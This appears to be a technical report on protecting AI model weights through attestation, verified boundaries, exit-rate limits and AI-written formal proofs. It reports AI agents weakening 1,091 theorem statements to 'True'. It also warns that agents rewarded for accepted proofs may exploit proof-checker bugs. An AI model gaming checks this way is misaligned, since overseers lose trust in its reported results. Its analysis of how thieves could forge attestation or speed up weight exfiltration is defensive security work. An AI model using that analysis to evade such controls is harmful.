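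Research in 2026 has mostly tried to work around the problem. *TEE Anchor* proposes that a machine should also prove that it belongs to a trustworthy organisation in whose buildings physical attacks are infeasible. This would stop an outsider from impersonating machines in a data centre with a key extracted from a server they bought. It would not protect against the organisation itself, although protection from whoever operates the machine was a main reason for using confidential computing.

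### What survives in an AI data centre

How much protection remains depends on how close the attacker gets to the hardware.

| What the attacker reaches | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The hypervisor and host operating system | Encryption of the virtual machine's memory and of the data sent to the GPU | Secrecy of timing and metadata; availability |
| The links between processor and GPUs | Encryption on PCIe, and on NVLink for Blackwell | Secrecy of NVLink traffic on Hopper |
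| The server's memory bus | Little beyond the GPU's own packaging | Secrecy of the virtual machine's memory, including its keys; attestation |
| The inside of a chip | No guarantee from the manufacturers | Possibly everything on that chip |

The first row assumes up-to-date firmware. Gu and colleagues cite several flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, some published in 2026, that manufacturers have to fix with updates. A key server should therefore reject reports from machines with old firmware, even if their signatures are valid.

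An attack on the memory bus also bypasses the main defence in the gateway example, the limit on outgoing bytes. That limit makes it slow to steal weights from the weights domain, but a thief with a forged report and a copy of the encrypted weights needs only the decryption key, which the key server sends in a single message. The proofs about SPDM and attested TLS don't cover this attack, because they assume the attestation key is secret. Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key once they learn of the theft, but revocation doesn't recover weights that a thief has already decrypted.

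A developer with its own data centre can reduce this risk with locks, cameras, tamper-evident racks and a rule that nobody works on a server alone. Its key server can also keep a list of the developer's machines and refuse all others, so an attestation key from a server bought elsewhere is useless. A developer that sends weights to a customer's machines doesn't control the building and can't see who opens a server. Attestation still protects against intruders who break in over the network, but keeping the weights from the customer depends on the contract and the customer's honesty.

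## What does verification cost, and what changes when AI writes the proofs?

Few organisations verify their software, mainly because a proof used to cost far more than the code it covered. AI systems have made proofs much cheaper since 2025. Proofs still need a sound proof checker and a correct specification, and both have failed in recent projects.

### What a line of verified code used to cost

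In 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. With 220 working days in a year, this gives

200,000 / 8,700 ≈ 23 lines of proof per line of code

20 × 220 / 8,700 ≈ 0.5 person-days per line of code.

The seL4 team's later figure of 25 person-years would raise the second result to about 0.6 person-days per line. At half a person-day per line, a guard with 100,000 lines of code would take more than 200 person-years to verify.

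The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. He argues that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than proving their absence, partly because much of the cost of bugs falls on users rather than developers.

### Why proofs need upkeep

A large proof consists of many smaller theorems that rely on each other, so a change in one place can break proofs elsewhere. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* contains a small example, simplified from ML-KEM. A function replaces a number x with its remainder after division by 3,329. It avoids the division by computing

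q = ⌊1,290,168 × x / 2³²⌋

and returning x − 3,329q. The theorem about this function states that if x is below 6,658, the function returns the right remainder and does not crash.

Suppose a programmer makes the library faster by letting numbers grow to 10,000 before reducing them. The program still works, because the formula is correct for every number up to about two million. But the theorem covers only numbers below 6,658, so the proofs of all the functions that rely on it fail. Somebody has to restate the theorem, prove it again and repair whatever else depended on the old limit.

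New versions of the proof tools can break proofs too. Changes to definitions that many proofs share tend to take the most work. The seL4 team had to repeat earlier proofs when it made its specification more precise.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

The Aeneas team, which verifies Rust code in Microsoft's SymCrypt library, now leaves most of the proof writing and repair to AI agents. The team has 237,000 lines of Lean, including specifications, for 16,700 lines of Rust, a ratio of about 14 to 1. That is not much lower than seL4's ratio, but people write far fewer of the lines. The team once needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to formalise, implement and verify another whole algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. The team doesn't present the difference as a measured speed-up, because its tools improved over the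 same period.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, verified a much narrower property across much more code. According to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, Anthropic's model Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash under stated conditions. An entry point is a function through which other programs use a library. Claude based the specifications on existing fuzz tests.

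Rocq checked the proofs, which concern RISC-V machine code and run to about 180 million lines. The project found hundreds of bugs, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. One appeared only when an image decoder received almost 64 megabytes of data and used more than two gigabytes of memory. In another, a counter in a decompression routine could fall below zero and cause an out-of-bounds write. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote proofs for the repaired versions.

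An image decoder that rejected every image would satisfy a theorem of this kind. The proofs are also limited to single-threaded programs with their libraries built in, running in a simulated Linux environment. Operators of ordinary x86 servers can benefit from the bug fixes, but the theorems don't apply to the binaries they run.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, addressed a deeper property. One expert directed AI agents working in parallel, and in about six weeks they moved the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The corresponding part of the original has 149,038 lines. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Of the expert's 1,071 interactions with them, only three gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about organising the work. Comparing the six weeks with the three person-years originally spent on CompCert overstates what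 the agents achieved, because they had a complete proof in another language to follow.

Wang and colleagues also tested an agent's ability to maintain verified code. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to modify the compiler so that it produced faster programs while keeping its correctness theorem. The agent completed 106 variants with full proofs, an average of one every 14 minutes, and programs compiled with the selected variant ran 11.7% faster than with the original CompCert. The same exercise in Rocq produced 40 variants and a gain of 2.3%. One attempt in each language isn't enough to show that Lean caused the difference. In both languages, though, the agent repeatedly changed a verified compiler and restored its proof within the 24 hours. Restoring the proof used to be the laborious part of maintenance.

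AI can now write far more proof than people could read. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the earlier formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem took six years and about 150,000 lines of Rocq. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel of a proof assistant does this mechanically. If an AI agent writes a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof. It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, provided that the kernel accepts only valid proofs and the theorem states the property people wanted to prove.

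In the summer of 2026, several people got invalid proofs past Lean's checker, although Kleppmann had written in December 2025 that a proof checker makes this "virtually impossible".

### The checker can be wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it and reported that it used no axioms (statements assumed without proof). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.

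*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a fault in how Lean's kernel checked the operation that takes one field out of a record. In one situation, the kernel did not check that the record had the right type, so a hostile program could treat one type of record as another and derive a contradiction. Brossard used the bug to prove that 0 = 1.

Kumar's false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the kernel bug, but the proof also exploited a second, unrelated bug in nanoda. The kernel bug also affected comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

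More bugs followed. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three further ways to prove "false", all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons and combined them, so whether it accepted two expressions as equal could depend on what it had compared before. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda rejects both.
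- The kernel skipped a check on certain expressions when it couldn't determine their type. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. Lean's developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, does not have this bug.
- A 32-bit counter in Lean's runtime could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Checkers that don't use this runtime were unaffected.

Independent checkers protect well against accidents, because a proof that happens to trigger a bug in one is unlikely to trigger a different bug in another. They protect less well against someone who searches each checker for a weakness. Lean's developers point out that the September bugs require deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from untrusted sources. An AI agent should count as an untrusted source, because if its developers reward it for every proof the kernel accepts, it may find that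 exploiting a bug is easier than proving the theorem, even though nobody intended fraud. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects more cases like Kumar's because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the repaired kernel, which takes computer time but little human effort.

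### True theorems that prove nothing useful

Even a perfect checker accepts a proof of an empty theorem, one that holds whatever the program does. A theorem can end up empty in several ways.

A theorem statement may be too weak. While translating CompCert, the agents reduced 1,091 theorem statements to the single word "True". Lean accepted the files, and "True" is trivial to prove. Wang and colleagues caught these errors because they had other agents compare every statement with the original before the main proof work began. The round-trip theorem for the Lean compression library is a less extreme case.

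An added axiom can also make a theorem empty. Lean has a command called `native_decide`, which answers a question by running compiled code and then takes the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits found that Lean's function for cutting out part of a text had two conflicting meanings. For an absurdly high starting position, the mathematical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two gives

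"" = "a truly marvelous proof",

which is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly throughout. Anyone who asked Lean to list the theorem's axioms would have seen the extra one.

The SymCrypt proofs also use `native_decide`, as the team discloses, so anyone relying on them has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Wang and colleagues checked 75,348 definitions and theorems in their project and found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

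Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot. Suppose a theorem about the example gateway assumes that every answer is at most 1,000 bytes long and includes a 2,000-byte signature. No answer can meet both conditions, so the theorem "if both conditions hold, no answer contains any weights" is true for every gateway, including one that sends out only weights. A list of axioms would not reveal the problem, because the assumptions are part of the theorem. In a real project they may be spread over dozens of files. Rute (2025) warned about inconsistent assumptions of this kind in AI-written proofs, but said such tricks had been rare so far.

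Reviewers can guard against contradictory assumptions by asking for one concrete case that satisfies all of them, such as x = 5,000 for the remainder function. They can also run the specification. The SymCrypt team wrote its specifications as programs and tested them against the examples published with each standard. Such testing would probably have exposed the rounding error in libcrux's specification.

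Another way to check a specification is to prove properties that a correct one should have. The SymCrypt team proved that decryption reverses encryption, and that ML-KEM's decryption failure rate is no higher than the one given in its standard. The second proof required calculating precisely how the small random errors build up during encryption and decryption.

Reviewers can also test a theorem by putting a known bug back into the program. If they delete the line that enforces the gateway's hourly limit and can still prove the theorem, the theorem does not cover the limit. This test also detects contradictory assumptions, because those make the theorem provable for every program, even one with a bug. DeepMind tested its Signal specifications this way, and the same method revealed the gap in IronFleet's. The test works only for the kinds of bug that reviewers think of planting.

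### Do specifications become the bottleneck?

Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Proofs are becoming easy to produce, and AI-written code increases the demand for them because people can't carefully review all of it. Kleppmann accepts that somebody still has to write and review the specifications, but considers writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand.

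The figures for seL4 support his claim. Its abstract specification is 4,970 lines long, which takes about 50 hours to read at 100 lines an hour. If writing and discussing it took 20 times as long, the total would be 1,000 hours, compared with about 35,000 hours for the proof. An AI system that wrote the proof without human help would cut the human work by about 97%, and nearly all the remaining work would be on the specification. Specifications can therefore become the bottleneck even as verification becomes practical for many more projects.

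Reviewers have had mixed results. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people may have to audit a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol, but that this was much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Setting each formal statement beside its English version made the work faster. But specialists missed the errors in libcrux's specification, and a team that produces ten times as many specifications will have less time for each.

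AI can also help with the review, as the audit of CompCert's translated theorems showed, but some defects got through 11 rounds of review and were found only during the proofs. Kleppmann calls the risk of losing subtleties in translation between plain and formal language manageable. That seems right for projects that check as thoroughly as this one did. But he also hopes that people could stop looking at the code altogether, which would require better specifications than most projects have yet achieved.

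Much of the difficulty depends on whether a reliable reference already exists. Cryptographers have published standards, and Anthropic and Theorem had fuzz tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool the company built to generate specifications for translating programs from Rocq to Lean. The tool uses the original program to derive a theorem that every correct translation must satisfy. People then don't have to write the specification, but a faithful translation will also reproduce any mistakes in the original.

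The developer of the example gateway could use such references for its parsers, cryptography and compiler. But making proofs easier to write doesn't help with free-text answers, because they still have no specification.

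## Where could verified boundaries protect AI infrastructure, and what would they leave exposed?

A limit on how many bytes may leave the weights domain is easy to specify, and engineers can enforce it without understanding the free-text answers, which have no specification. A 2026 draft standard for AI developers relies on such a limit to slow thieves who have beaten every other defence. The draft doesn't require any component to be formally verified, and the servers that hold the accelerators can't yet run on a verified hypervisor.

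### What the security levels ask for

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A developer can withstand amateurs at SL1, professionals looking for easy targets at SL2, and criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders at SL3. SL4 and SL5 are meant for attackers as capable as states, with SL5 covering the most capable of them when the developer is a top priority. Lisa Thiergart, who leads a task force on SL5, guessed in the talk *Security* that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few had begun work on SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach SL5.

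RAND notes that few people need to read the weights in full, so developers can offer "copy-resistant interfaces" that let staff use a model without getting the file. According to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, RAND also strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 once it is available. SecurityWeek quoted RAND as saying that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible".

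In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the highest security level into detailed requirements. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

| Area | Main requirements in the draft |
|---|---|
| Isolation | The developer's SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and run only approved, signed code. Each enclave occupies a single facility. |
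| Network boundaries | Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Links between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. |
| Accelerators | Each chip proves its identity, keeps the host out of its protected memory, encrypts traffic to other chips and runs only signed code. |
| Data transfer | Outside data waits in a separate staging area for screening. Transfers above the speed limit travel on encrypted physical media. |

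The gateway example would not comply, because its service domain exchanges data with customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its models internally to automate AI research. The example's weights domain still closely resembles a Weight Enclave, and the speed limit works the same way for both.

### Is formal proof required?

The draft never requires formal proof. It comes closest in a passage about accelerator kernels, which are programs that run on the chip, not operating-system kernels. An attacker who controls the host might combine several approved operations into a sequence that reveals the weights. One remedy the draft suggests is to fuse the operations into larger programs "verified to not exfiltrate data", but it doesn't specify what counts as verification. Formal models of security policy appear only in a passage copied from NIST's catalogue, not in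 the draft's own guidance.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, with strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols between the partitions. RAND says that developers can build these facilities today with proven technologies. But it also recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so the claim is about the available parts and hasn't been tested in a finished facility. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

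Thiergart and colleagues are less confident about the accelerators. They note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's processor, and that chip makers take years to develop new security features. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, as a way to remove the processor from the trusted computing base.

The draft sets no number for the speed limit and doesn't say whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time, and whether fused programs are practical for work such as training. Engineers could prove that a device enforces any given limit, but nobody can judge whether the limit is low enough until the developer chooses one. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may say more about proof.

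### Where verified components would go

The example has places for four kinds of verified component, and they differ widely in how much a developer could install today.

| Component | Job in the example | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation kernel on the gateway | Keeps the guard and the network drivers apart | A deployed verified product, seL4, with full security proofs on a few boards |
| Isolation kernel on the accelerator hosts | Keeps virtual machines apart | Nothing verified for accelerator servers |
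| Guard on the exit path | Checks the format of answers and counts bytes | Deployed verified parsers, and research prototypes of complete guards |
| Diode for incoming updates or outgoing logs | Makes a link one-way | Deployed products with high-level certificates |
| Attested key release | Gives the decryption key only to approved machines | Deployed products, with proofs for some of the protocols |

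Work on the timing gap in seL4's proofs continues. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, updated the kernel's developers on verifying time protection and communication between domains.

Complete guard designs, such as the seL4 prototype by Daughety and colleagues, still lack proofs of their filters. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* describes a hardware alternative. One circuit checks the data and another controls access to memory, so malicious software on the processor can't bypass the checks. The circuits carried short messages up to seven times as fast as ordinary network software, and longer ones up to four times as fast. Engineers can specify the policy formally, but they would still need to prove that the circuit follows it.

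Incoming updates would pass through a diode into the staging area, where software would screen them for malicious code and poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a sophisticated attacker has designed it. As with free-text answers, harmful content has no precise definition to verify a filter against.

A diode for outgoing logs would create a second exit, so the logs would have to pass through the same limiter as the answers or a separate one.

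For key release, NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can read the unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary. This includes the inference runtime, the large program that loads the model and computes its answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list hardware isolation and attestation of the running software among the guarantees a service provider must give. As with firmware, attestation can't show that the runtime is free of bugs.

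### No verified hypervisor beneath the accelerators

No cloud provider appears to offer accelerators on a verified hypervisor. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine runs on general-purpose Graviton5 instances. Even if Amazon used it on accelerator servers, the current proof would not cover PCI device management, which hypervisors typically use to assign accelerators to customers' virtual machines. TII, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, has promoted seL4 as a hypervisor, but for small devices at the edge of a network.

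*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names two widely used programs as candidates for verification: KVM and Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run small virtual machines. It estimates the work from seL4's 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, and assumes that effort grows with the square of the code size. For n lines of code this gives

effort = 20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

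Firecracker's 50,000 lines would take 500 person-years to verify, and KVM's 150,000 lines would take 4,500. The essay's forecast is that AI will make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years, which would still leave at least 50 person-years for Firecracker and 450 for KVM. These figures are very rough because they come from one project, and some of the AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest a larger speed-up.

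The formula helps explain why Amazon and the SeKVM team each split off a small core. Under the same assumptions, a 5,000-line isolation layer would take about five person-years.

### An assurance case for the exit rate

Suppose the developer limits the gateway to 10 gigabytes a day and wants to show that the weights cannot leave through it any faster than that. This claim is much easier to support than "no weights leave", because the limiter counts every outgoing byte, whether or not it carries weights.

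| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that leaves through the gateway passes the limiter | Proof of intransitive noninterference for the kernel; inspection of the cables | The configuration matches the proof; network cards cannot reach other partitions' memory | A second network card, or a card with access to too much memory |
| The limiter releases at most 10 gigabytes in any 24 hours | Proof about the counter; measurements on the link | The clock is accurate; the count survives a restart | An attacker who changes the clock or restarts the gateway |
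| The installed gateway is the one that engineers analysed | Attestation; seals on the hardware | The signing keys are secret; the chips are genuine | A stolen key or a substituted board |
| No single person can raise the limit | Approval by two people; records of every change | The two people act independently | Bribery, coercion or an emergency override |

Of this evidence, only the kernel proof exists today, and only for particular boards. The developer would have to produce the rest.

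The wording of the second sub-claim matters. If the limiter allowed 10 gigabytes per calendar day, an attacker with a fast link could send 10 gigabytes just before midnight and another 10 just after. If the count reset at each restart, nine restarts a day would allow 100 gigabytes a day.

A link that is physically too slow to exceed the limit would avoid both problems. Ten gigabytes a day is

10¹⁰ × 8 / 86,400 ≈ 926,000 bits a second.

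Inspectors could confirm this speed with a test instrument, and no software would have to count anything. A fixed speed would also fit the draft's requirement for a limit enforced by hardware. But the gateway couldn't save unused capacity for busy hours. It could send about 3.3 million answers of 3,000 bytes a day, but never more than about 39 a second.

### What the 100 days depend on

If the weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, the minimum time to steal them is

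size / (number of exits × limit) = 1,000 / (1 × 10) = 100 days.

This is a worst case for the developer because it assumes that the attacker controls every outgoing byte and customers receive nothing. It can still be far too optimistic if one of its inputs is wrong.

| Situation | Time to steal the weights |
|---|---|
| One terabyte, one exit | 100 days |
| The attacker compresses the weights to a quarter of their size | 25 days |
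| Five exits, each with its own limit | 20 days |
| Compression and five exits | 5 days |
| A forgotten connection at one gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |

An attacker inside the weights domain could compress the weights before sending them. Rounding each 16-bit number to four bits, for example, would cut the size to a quarter and leave a somewhat worse model. The developer should therefore base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

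An approved design can include more than one exit for model weights. The draft lets a developer run several Weight Enclaves, each with its own limit. If five of them hold the same model, an attacker who has penetrated all five could take a different fifth of the model from each. Physical media are another exit, and a single drive can hold the whole model. The limiter doesn't count data carried on a drive, so protection depends on the drive's encryption and the people who handle it.

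The last row of the table shows the effect of a false assumption. The limiter would work correctly and the assurance case for the gateway would remain true, but the weights would leave by another route.

A delay of 100 days helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. The limit does little to protect smaller secrets, such as the key to an encrypted backup. In another report, RAND warns that the ideas behind a model are spread across code, documents and people, and are much harder to contain than weights. Ten megabytes of source code would pass through the limiter in under 90 seconds. Competitors could also train their own model on the original model's answers (distillation) without taking any weights.

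Thiergart and colleagues state the main condition, which is that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest reducing the output, for instance by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and releasing only the final answer.

### What stays outside

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, reprints RAND's list of 38 ways to attack an AI developer, in nine groups. Proofs about boundary software would help mainly with two groups, running unauthorised code and undermining access controls. The others include stolen passwords, bribery, break-ins and tampered equipment. In the example, the following parts would stay exposed:

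- Accelerator firmware and drivers. Neither has a published proof of correctness as a whole.
- Cluster management. In NVIDIA's design for delivering encrypted models to customers, Kubernetes, a common program for managing large groups of machines, still schedules the work. Servers also contain baseboard management controllers, small separate computers through which administrators can control a machine remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends putting the management network in the most sensitive category.
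- Administrators. The draft standard requires two people to approve operations on the weights. It also concedes that private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can.
- The supply chain. A chip with a hidden backdoor would violate the assumptions of every proof about the software running on it. The draft recommends inspecting critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests.
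- Configuration. Peraton Labs describes existing diodes and hypervisors as prone to misconfiguration, and incorrect configuration is also on RAND's list.

AI developers attributed several security incidents in 2026 to misconfigured test environments, which a proof about a kernel would not have prevented.

### What to pay for first

One view is that developers should start by verifying the few components on every path. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, far too many to verify. The limiter, the guard and the key server are much smaller, and an attacker on the network would have to get past at least one of them. By the formula above, verifying a limiter with 2,000 lines of code would take less than one person-year. Nevo also wants DARPA to dedicate a formal-methods programme to frontier AI systems and to develop techniques that non-specialists can use.

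Others would begin with simpler measures. The Foundation for American Innovation advises developers to start from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems until there is a standard for AI data centres. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) examines where these centres still have security gaps. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes network segmentation, which makes sensitive machines harder to reach. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating Robustness for Boundary Controls* (2019) says that all the mechanisms protecting a boundary should be equally robust. By that rule, a verified guard is a poor investment if an ordinary maintenance connection crosses the same boundary.

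Developers have reason to close exits before verifying the ones that remain. If two exits are each limited to 10 gigabytes a day, stealing one terabyte takes at least 50 days. Closing one raises the minimum to 100 days. Verifying both would give the developer more confidence in the 50-day minimum but would not raise it. Closing an exit also leaves one fewer component to verify.

However, a developer that plans to verify the gateway later has to choose suitable hardware at the start. The existing seL4 proofs don't cover an ordinary multicore x86 server, so the developer would have to replace the server or pay for a new proof.
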